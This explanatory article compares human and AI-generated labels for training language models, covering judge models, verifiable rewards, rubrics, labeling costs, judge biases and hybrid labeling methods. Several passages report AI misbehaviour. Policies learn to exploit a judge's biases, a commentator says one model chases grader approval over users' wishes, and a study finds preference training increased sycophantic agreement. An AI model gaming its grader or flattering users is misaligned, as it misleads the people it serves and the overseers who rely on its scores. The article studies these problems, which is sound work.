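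Training on human and AI labels together did no better than training on human labels alone. In another variation, the researchers dropped the reward model and had a small judge model score each new response from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained with a reward model and the same size of judge, or 56% after adjusting for length. One likely reason is that the scores always apply to the policy's current outputs, while stored labels become outdated as the policy changes.

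### Where plain AI labels failed

Summaries and polite refusals don't require the judge to solve a problem. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found that AI feedback was much less reliable when one answer was right and the other wrong. The team, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used GPT-3.5 as the judge and had people check samples of 500 pairs:

| Type of prompt | Plain AI labels | Staged method |
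|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Other tasks | 57% | 57% |

On multiple-choice problems, the judge did slightly worse than a coin toss. It tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct. The staged method separates correctness from style:

1. The judge model compares the final answer in each response with a known correct answer.
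2. The software sorts the responses into right and wrong, and every right one beats every wrong one.
3. The judge compares the reasoning of the right responses with each other. Wrong responses tie.

The method covered only mathematics and multiple choice, so the last two rows of the table did not change. The improvement in the first two rows depends on having correct answers to check against, so it doesn't mean the judge became better at solving problems. The figures also leave out ties, which probably makes the staged method look better, because it never has to choose between two wrong answers.

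Li and colleagues then trained a policy on each set of labels and tested it on 240 prompts. The model answered 151 of them satisfactorily before this training, 140 after training on plain AI labels, and 156 after training on the staged labels. People still preferred the plain-label model's answers to the original model's in 58% of direct comparisons. Those answers were more detailed, but some of the added detail was wrong. Differences of this size on 240 prompts could easily be due to chance, but scores on standard tests also fell after training on plain labels.

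The paper's cost comparison contains a mistake. Each prompt had nine responses, which make 36 pairs, and labeling all 36 with AI cost 0.35 yuan using the staged method. Human labels cost 6.3 yuan per pair, with three people judging each one, so 36 pairs would cost about 227 yuan. The paper gives roughly 150 yuan, enough for only about 24 pairs. With the corrected figure, human labels cost about 650 times as much as AI labels. But a team wouldn't need all 36 human comparisons, since sorting nine responses takes about 19. Those would cost about 120 yuan, or about 340 times the AI price.

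### Rewards from automatic checks

A team that already has correct answers or tests to check responses against can often replace preference labels with a verifiable reward, which is a score from an automatic check. A mathematics response might earn 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, and a program might earn 1 only if it passes every test.

Training can use these scores without a reward model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same problem, and the software subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. If 4 of 16 responses are right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right responses, now at +0.75, more likely and the wrong ones, at −0.25, less likely.

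If all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing. This happens in about 85% of groups for a problem that the policy solves either 1% or 99% of the time. A team using verifiable rewards therefore needs problems of suitable difficulty, and harder ones as the policy improves.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the set of 93,244 tasks that NVIDIA released for this kind of training. The set includes competition mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and programming problems with up to 50 tests each. Some tasks check only the form of the answer, such as whether structured data follows a given template. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a simpler example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check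 the first letter of each sentence, but it can't judge whether the poem is good.

Some of these checks also involve a language model. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used a DeepSeek model to decide whether answers to mathematics and science questions matched the known ones. This is easier than choosing between two essays because the judge is given the correct answer. Checking solutions to the company's programming problems, 2,847 of them from past Olympiad-level competitions, required only a compiler and tests.

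Automatic scoring makes very large runs affordable. The main reinforcement learning stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super ran for 120 updates with at least 8,192 responses in each, or at least 983,000 in total.

### Rubrics for work that a program can't check

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. An expert writes it once, and a judge model can then apply it to every response the policy produces. For a request to summarise a lease, the rubric might require the correct notice period, a warning about the penalty clause and a length under 300 words. The judge model checks each of these narrow requirements instead of making one broad judgement about which summary is better.

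Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, tested such rewards at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They trained NVIDIA's model separately on five datasets:

| Work | What the model gets | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A request to change a real program | 1 if every hidden test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Complex instructions | A request with many conditions | Share of the rubric met, with a bonus for meeting all of it |
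| Office tools | A request inside a simulated company | Share of requirements met, but zero or less after a forbidden change |
| Charts | A question about a professional chart | 1 if the judge marks the answer correct, otherwise 0 |
| Documents | A question about a PDF | Share of the rubric met, with a bonus for meeting all of it |

A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the grading for all of these except software. For complex instructions and documents, the reward is

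$$\frac{c + 0.5a}{1.5}$$

where $c$ is the share of criteria that the response meets and $a$ is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. A response that meets nine out of ten criteria scores 0.6, and one that meets all ten scores 1. The first nine criteria add about 0.07 each, while completing the list adds 0.4. This gives the policy a strong reason to fix its last mistake.

Scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points on all 12 main tests. The model trained on office tools went from 14.8% to 27.5% on AutomationBench, another group's test, which uses programs to check the results. Surge AI has an interest in showing that its datasets work, so results on outside tests like this one carry more weight. The software gains didn't extend to the older SWE-bench Verified test, where the score stayed about the same. The study didn't train a model on preference labels for comparison, so it shows that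 rubrics can work but not that they work better than labels.

Expert rubrics contain mistakes too. In Surge AI's 100-task document test, an audit by AI models flagged 49 criteria as broken and 27 others as needing clearer grading instructions. Correcting for these raised the measured improvement from 13.8 to 18.6 points. In training, a broken criterion would penalise good answers every time the judge applied it.

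### When a rubric pays for itself

Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour spends two hours writing and testing a rubric, for a fixed cost of $200. The judge model charges half a cent to check one criterion, and the rubric has ten, so grading a response costs 5 cents and grading a pair costs 10. If a human comparison costs $h$ dollars, the rubric breaks even after

$$n = \frac{200}{h - 0.10}$$

pairs. The costs of the rubric are invented, but the human prices come from the earlier estimates:

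| Human judgement that the rubric replaces | Price per pair | Pairs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat responses, one rater | $0.91 | 247 |
| Long responses, one rater | $6.67 | 30 |
| Long responses, three raters | $20.02 | 10 |
| Professional work, one expert | about $100 | 2 |

If training uses the same prompt five times and the policy writes 16 responses each time, the judge grades 80 responses, the equivalent of 40 pairs. The rubric would then be cheaper than human comparisons for everything in the table except short chat.

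This assumes that people would otherwise compare all those responses themselves, but in ordinary RLHF they judge only a sample. Writing a separate rubric for each of 10,000 prompts would cost $2 million, which would also buy about 300,000 single-rater comparisons of long responses. A reward model trained on those comparisons could score answers to new prompts, whereas a rubric written for a question about one lease can't be used to score an answer about tax. Rubrics are most worthwhile when the correct content is specific to the task and a general reward model would be unlikely to recognise it.

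Having a language model write the rubrics can lower the fixed cost. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a small model trained on 19,000 machine-written rubrics for creative and other open-ended writing. When larger models revised their work using the small model's criteria, the revisions scored as well as or slightly better than those based on human-curated rubrics. That test used the rubrics to guide revision, so it doesn't show how well they would work as a training reward.

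*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) still relied on human comparisons, using people's preferences between research reports to train a model that writes a new rubric for each question. AI research agents trained with these rubrics did better than agents trained with rubrics from GPT-5 or with one general rubric written by people. The general rubric was a weak baseline, since an expert who wrote criteria for each question might have done much better.

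### What recent models train on

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show how developers combine these signals. The clearest come from makers of open models: NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Human judgements | AI judgements | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Paid comparisons from HelpSteer3 and public votes from the website Arena | A judge model trained on those comparisons | Mathematics, science, code, formatting |
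| Nemotron 3.5 Super | "Newly collected preference data", amount not stated | A judge model that averages scores on several rubrics | Code, mathematics, science, video |
| Olmo 3 | None in the two parts described below | 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model | Mathematics, code, instruction following |
| DeepSeek-V4 | A "minimal set" of annotations, number not stated | The model grades its own outputs with the help of rubrics | Rules and test cases |

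In the two NVIDIA models, the judge is trained on human comparisons. The judge for Nemotron 3 Nano scores two responses for helpfulness and ranks them, and is rewarded during training for matching the human raters' judgments. Once trained, it labels the policy's outputs. NVIDIA chose this kind of judge because several studies had found that it performs better on unfamiliar responses than an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and is harder for the policy to exploit.

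The judge also makes far more comparisons than people could. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the judge compared every pair of responses to each prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 responses. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA instead compared each response with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 model, so 16 responses would need only 16 comparisons.

Human preferences remained a substantial part of the Nemotron 3.5 Super recipe. NVIDIA trained specialist models and then combined their skills in one final model. The specialist trained mainly on preferences handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of this process and 30% in the second. Because these shares count prompts, they only roughly indicate how much the preferences influenced the final model.

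Many of Olmo 3's preference labels come from a fixed rule, with no rater comparing the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs labeled with the rule that Melikidze and colleagues tested, which always marks a large model's response as better than a small one's. The study also found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistaken or unsupported views more than twice as often after the preference stage as before it, and that the rule-labeled pairs contributed more to the problem than the GPT-judged pairs did.

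*Olmo 3* reports the best overall results from preference training followed by training with verifiable rewards. On tests where verifiable rewards didn't raise scores, such as the chat test AlpacaEval, the model with preference training often still scored higher than the one without it.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from ordinary RLHF. For tasks that are hard to check, it stopped using reward models that give a single score. Instead, it uses reinforcement learning to train the policy both to respond and to judge responses. DeepSeek credits this with better performance from very few human annotations, but it does not say how many, so its use of human labels cannot be compared with anyone else's.

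Open models are also trained using other open models. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* started as a Qwen model from Alibaba, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 generated many of the worked solutions used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super. Any human preferences that shaped those models therefore indirectly influenced NVIDIA's models.

Much less is public about the leading closed models, including how their developers divide the judging between people and AI. OpenAI confirmed in its account of the GPT-4o update that it had used user ratings in training, but did not say how much weight they had relative to other signals. Lambert writes that many new projects use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of collecting human preferences.

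### From choosing answers to writing tasks

For Surge AI's five datasets, experts write requests, accepted answers and rubrics, and tests or a judge model grade the responses. No one has to choose between two responses. Lambert describes the same change more broadly, saying that apart from preference data, most human work now goes into writing prompts and into difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do. The writer Katya's first project through Mercor was this kind of work.

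Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Surge AI's experts later wrote the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF, Meta's test of how well models follow instructions, which has about 1,600 tasks. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because AdvancedIF is a test, not a training set, but a rubric can be used to grade any number of models without further human work.

A task also stays useful longer than a preference label. Labels become outdated as the policy changes, but a task's hidden tests or rubric can still score new responses. A task stops being useful when the policy solves it nearly every time and its responses all earn the same reward. NVIDIA therefore measures how difficult tasks are for the current model before training on them. As models improve, people have to write harder tasks, which takes more expertise and time.

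## Where human labels are still needed

When a judge model grades responses against an expert's rubric, people still have to label a sample of the same responses to check whether the judge grades as the expert would. The team can then count how often the judge matches the human labels. A second judge model can't replace this check, because the two models may share the same mistakes.

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat a model judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining its answers to several versions of a prompt. The reference labels used to test a judge sometimes come from a model too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on the quality of code in 54 folders. Human experts had scored 15 of these, and a model calibrated against the experts labelled the other 39. The measured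 agreement is therefore mostly with a model, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness.

### Biases in judge models

Swapping the order of two responses still affects recent models' verdicts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Reversing a pair changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models that shifted most also tended to be the least accurate, even after the researchers averaged over the two orders. Averaging cancels a preference for one position, but it adds no information about which proposal is better.

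Length and style are harder to deal with, because a team can't swap them between two responses. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies in which judges favoured longer answers and answers with lists, whatever their quality, and rated their own outputs above other models'. A longer answer may also be better, so a team needs human labels to tell how much of the judge's preference for length is a mistake. If people choose the longer answer in 55% of pairs and the judge chooses it in 70% of the same pairs (both figures invented), only the extra 15 percentage points suggest a bias.

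A judge's bias toward its own style matters most when a model grades its own outputs during training, as DeepSeek-V4 does. All the responses then come from the same model, but some will be closer than others to the style it scores highest, and training could reward those.

Judges that score one response at a time can also be less precise than their scale suggests. GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 in ELITR-Bench, but comparison with human scores showed that it distinguished only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A response that such a judge gives a reward of 9 may therefore be no better than one it gives a 6. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites the ELITR-Bench result as its reason for using a three-point scale.

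These biases do more damage in training than in a single test, because the policy learns to exploit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish how the model came to behave this way.

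### Correcting a judge with human labels

Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every bias and fix each one. Another approach is to measure the total error directly. Suppose a team wants to know how often a new model answers correctly:

1. The judge marks a very large number of the model's answers and accepts 80% of them.
2. People check a small random sample of answers that the judge has also marked.
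3. In that sample, people accept 90% and the judge accepts 81%, so the judge is 9 points too harsh.
4. The team adds 9 points to the judge's 80% and gets a corrected estimate of 89%.

This is right on average however biased the judge is. How much human work it saves depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones from answer to answer. Statisticians measure this with the correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the marks are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. If $n$ human labels would give a certain precision without a judge, the best correction needs

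$$n(1-\rho^2)$$

labels for the same precision, even with unlimited free marks from the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better under their assumptions.

The paper's main result is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so correcting the judge saves at most half of the human labels.

Suppose a new model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. There are then 100 wrong answers to find, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If it misses 40 of the wrong answers, it catches 60, and its other 60 mistakes must be right answers that it rejected. However many wrong answers it catches, it rejects the same number of right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. With a less accurate judge, fewer than half are correct.

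Here are three judges that each mark 90% of the answers correctly:

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Judge's estimate of the model's accuracy | $\rho^2$ | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 0.44 | 556 |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 0.20 | 802 |
| 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.04 | 964 |

The first judge catches every wrong answer but saves less than half the labels, and the last saves almost none. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would also be right 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate is poor evidence that a judge is useful.

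A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and 20 incorrectly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives A 95% and B 85%, when the true scores are 85% and 95%. This is an extreme case, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version with real models. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, judged the ten best models on that test, their order changed substantially.

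Without further assumptions, a judge with 85% agreement can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points, but the best models often differ by two or three points.

### What the limit assumes

The proof assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction doesn't use the content of the prompts. The limit of one half also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge that can run a test suite or consult a known answer may be far more accurate than the model it evaluates, and so can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as that model, the maximum saving rises from one half to three quarters.

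Dorner and colleagues also measured what share of labels a model judge could save on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. The savings were below half except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and on MMLU they were often far below half. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks increased the savings, but they were still less than half when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

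For pairwise comparisons, the saving is easy to estimate. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge makes mistakes equally in both directions, a judge that matches the human label with probability $a$ has a correlation of $2a-1$. It therefore saves a share of $(2a-1)^2$ of the labels:

| Judge matches the human label | Human labels saved, at most |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 78% | 31% |
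| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 81% |

The 85% row is about GPT-4's rate of agreement with experts on MT-Bench. The 78% row matches the rate for the best judge that Lee and colleagues tested on summaries.

All of this concerns evaluation, where the aim is an unbiased estimate of how good a model is. It doesn't mean people must supply half the training labels. A policy can improve when trained on labels that are biased or often wrong, and policies trained entirely on AI labels have matched policies trained on human ones.

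Evaluation also takes far fewer labels. About 400 are enough to measure a score of 90% to within three percentage points. At $6.67 for each comparison of two long responses, halving that number saves about $1,300. The limit costs more when a team needs precise scores for many models, or when each judgement takes an expert an hour.

The same mathematics applies to hired raters. If they are less accurate than the model they evaluate, correcting their labels with a few expert ones saves at most half of the expert labels that would otherwise be needed.

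### Judging research proposals

Judge models do worst where nobody can check the answer and even experts often disagree. Baig and colleagues chose such a task deliberately. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged them:

1. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, and recorded how confident they were.
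2. They split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.
3. The team kept comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.
4. It let each proposal appear in at most ten comparisons, which left 92.

To estimate how well people do on these 92, the team compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores matched the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41%.

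Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the test is so small that the best of 19 models guessing independently would probably have scored about 60%. Fable 5 may have done better than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. But two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although both do very well on general tests of AI agents.

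One cause of the failures was a bias that a standard check for length or position would have missed. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt. But when both proposals came from the same prompt, the prompt still seemed to drive 42% of the models' predictions. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

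Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it matched only about four of the other 18 pairs, where random guessing would match about nine.

The human standard needs some qualification too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% only after discussion, and only for judgements they were strongly confident about. The models had no such discussion, and in an online thread about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

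Good labels for this task are expensive. Each researcher spent about 18 minutes on a set of three proposals and 12 more discussing it. For four researchers and 45 sets, that comes to 90 hours, or almost an hour for each of the 92 comparisons that were kept. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a comparison cost about $98.

Collecting more labels later is also hard. *EuroExec* (2026), which found that leading models fell short of experts on European executives' decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would give different numbers. An organisation also loses access to the original experts over time, so it can't easily add newer models to the test.

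AI models can do well at research when an experiment provides the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable results, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental compute. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, but the contrast suggests that human labels matter most where no measurement can replace them.

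### Where AI labels are good enough

Human labels are much harder to justify for ordinary chat. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments matched those of human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues got better results from AI labels than from human ones.

Whether human labels are needed can differ between two quite similar datasets. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless chat. For each dataset, they trained one model on labels from GPT-4o and another on human labels. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared their outputs with those of the starting model. On summaries, it preferred the model trained on AI labels 59.2% of the time and the one trained on human labels 60.2%. On chat, the figures were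 49.2% and 55.7%, so the AI labels brought no improvement.

Before paying for human labels, a team therefore needs to know whether the judge is good enough for this kind of task and, if it isn't, which pairs people should label.

### Predicting where people help

Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a way to choose those pairs, developed at the Allen Institute for AI. It starts from MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs that carry both human labels and GPT-4 labels:

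1. The researchers made many versions of the dataset, each with a different mix of human and AI labels.
2. They trained a reward model on each version and tested it on RewardBench.
3. They recorded which kinds of pairs had human labels in each version, using features such as the length of the prompt and the similarity of the two responses.
4. From these results, they fitted a formula that predicts the RewardBench score of any mix.
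5. For a new dataset, software tries out many possible mixes, and the formula picks the most promising one without training a reward model on each.
6. People label the pairs that this mix assigns to them, and a language model labels the rest.

The reward model scored higher when about 37% of MultiPref had human labels and the rest had AI labels than when all of it had human labels. The researchers found a similar pattern on three other datasets. At 91 cents for a human label and six cents for an AI one, labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost about $3,700 instead of $9,100. But the first team to do it must also buy both kinds of label for the trial data and train all the reward models.

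Human labels helped most on pairs of middling difficulty, with moderately complex requests or moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need a person, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI. That explanation fits the paid crowdworkers who labelled MultiPref, but specialists might be worth paying for on the hardest pairs.

### Finding the labels a judge got wrong

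Xu and colleagues start with an AI judge's labels on every pair and use a reward model to look for mistakes. The reward model trains on these labels and learns the patterns behind most of them. If it then gives a higher score to the response that the judge rejected, that label is inconsistent with the others and may be wrong.

The method sorts pairs by the score of the judge's choice minus the score of the rejected response. In this invented example, the software treats gaps of more than 2 as strong:

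| Judge's choice minus rejected response | Likely meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| +3.1 | The label fits the general pattern | Keep the AI label |
| +0.3 | No clear pattern | Mostly leave the pair out for now |
| −0.6 | The label may be wrong | Ask a person |
| −3.0 | The label contradicts the pattern | Reverse it without asking anyone |

A new reward model trains on the kept labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated several times so that the AI labels don't outweigh it. The software then sorts the pairs again, and the process repeats for several rounds. These rounds use a quarter of the dataset, and the final reward model then labels the whole dataset.

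Here the system looks for answers that the judge probably got wrong, whereas ordinary active query selection looks for answers that the reward model can't predict.

| | Chat | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o's match with human labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Final reward model's match with human labels | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Preferred to the starting model, all AI labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
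| Preferred, with random pairs sent to people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Preferred, with suspect pairs sent to people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Preferred, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On chat, human labels on chosen pairs helped much more than the same number on random pairs. The human labels were also essential, since accuracy on the chat data rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% when Xu and colleagues ran five rounds without any.

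AI labels cost money too, so having people label only 6% of the comparisons saves less than 94% of the cost. For 100,000 short chat comparisons, 6,000 human labels would cost about $5,500 and the AI labels about $6,000. The total is 13% of the $91,000 that human labels alone would cost, not counting any computing for the repeated training.

There is also reason to doubt that ordinary raters would give such good results. On the chat data, Bai and colleagues' reward model matched raters' choices at most 74% of the time, and on Reddit summaries even a perfect judge would match only about 83% of an ordinary rater's labels. Scores near 90% suggest that the labels in this experiment were much more consistent than a rater's usual answers. Some of ordinary raters' corrections would be wrong, and the method would repeat those errors several times in training.

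### When the judge is confidently wrong

Xu and colleagues' method assumes that the judge is roughly right and that its mistakes stand out. GPT-4o mini, a somewhat weaker judge, began 2.6 to 5.6 percentage points behind GPT-4o but almost caught up once people had labelled 10% of the pairs. That doesn't mean the method can handle mistakes that follow a pattern.

If a judge nearly always prefers the longer answer to medical questions, even when the shorter one is safer, the reward model will learn to score long medical answers highly. The wrong labels will have large positive gaps, so the method will keep them. The few labels that correctly favor short answers will look like mistakes, and the software may reverse them without human review.

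The models seem to have made this kind of error on the proposals in *TASTE* that came from the same prompt. A reward model trained on the models' labels would probably learn to favour proposals that answer the prompt closely, and would treat labels based on the researchers' instructions as exceptions.

As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. This would reveal a judge that was badly wrong across the whole task, but probably not one with a narrower bias. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, the sample has fewer than 50. If raters make mistakes on one pair in six, they will disagree with about 8 of 50 labels even when the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong on a tenth of the pairs, they will disagree with about 12, a difference that could easily be chance.

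Hybrid Preferences is less exposed to this problem because it measures whether human labels improved the reward model, rather than relying on the judge's confidence or the pattern in its labels. It can therefore show that human labels are needed for a kind of pair that GPT-4 consistently gets wrong. But the features it records have to distinguish that kind of pair, and RewardBench has to test it. If neither captures medical safety, for example, the formula has no basis for sending those pairs to a person.

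With either method, people should therefore also label some pairs chosen at random, including ones that look safe. Labels on suspect pairs alone give a misleading estimate of the judge's overall accuracy, because the judge is unusually likely to be wrong on those pairs. In the example above, a random sample of 400 pairs would produce about 93 disagreements instead of 67, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. At 91 cents each, those labels would cost $364. To find a bias that affects only medical questions, the team would need a few hundred medical pairs and raters who know enough medicine to notice when the shorter answer is safer.
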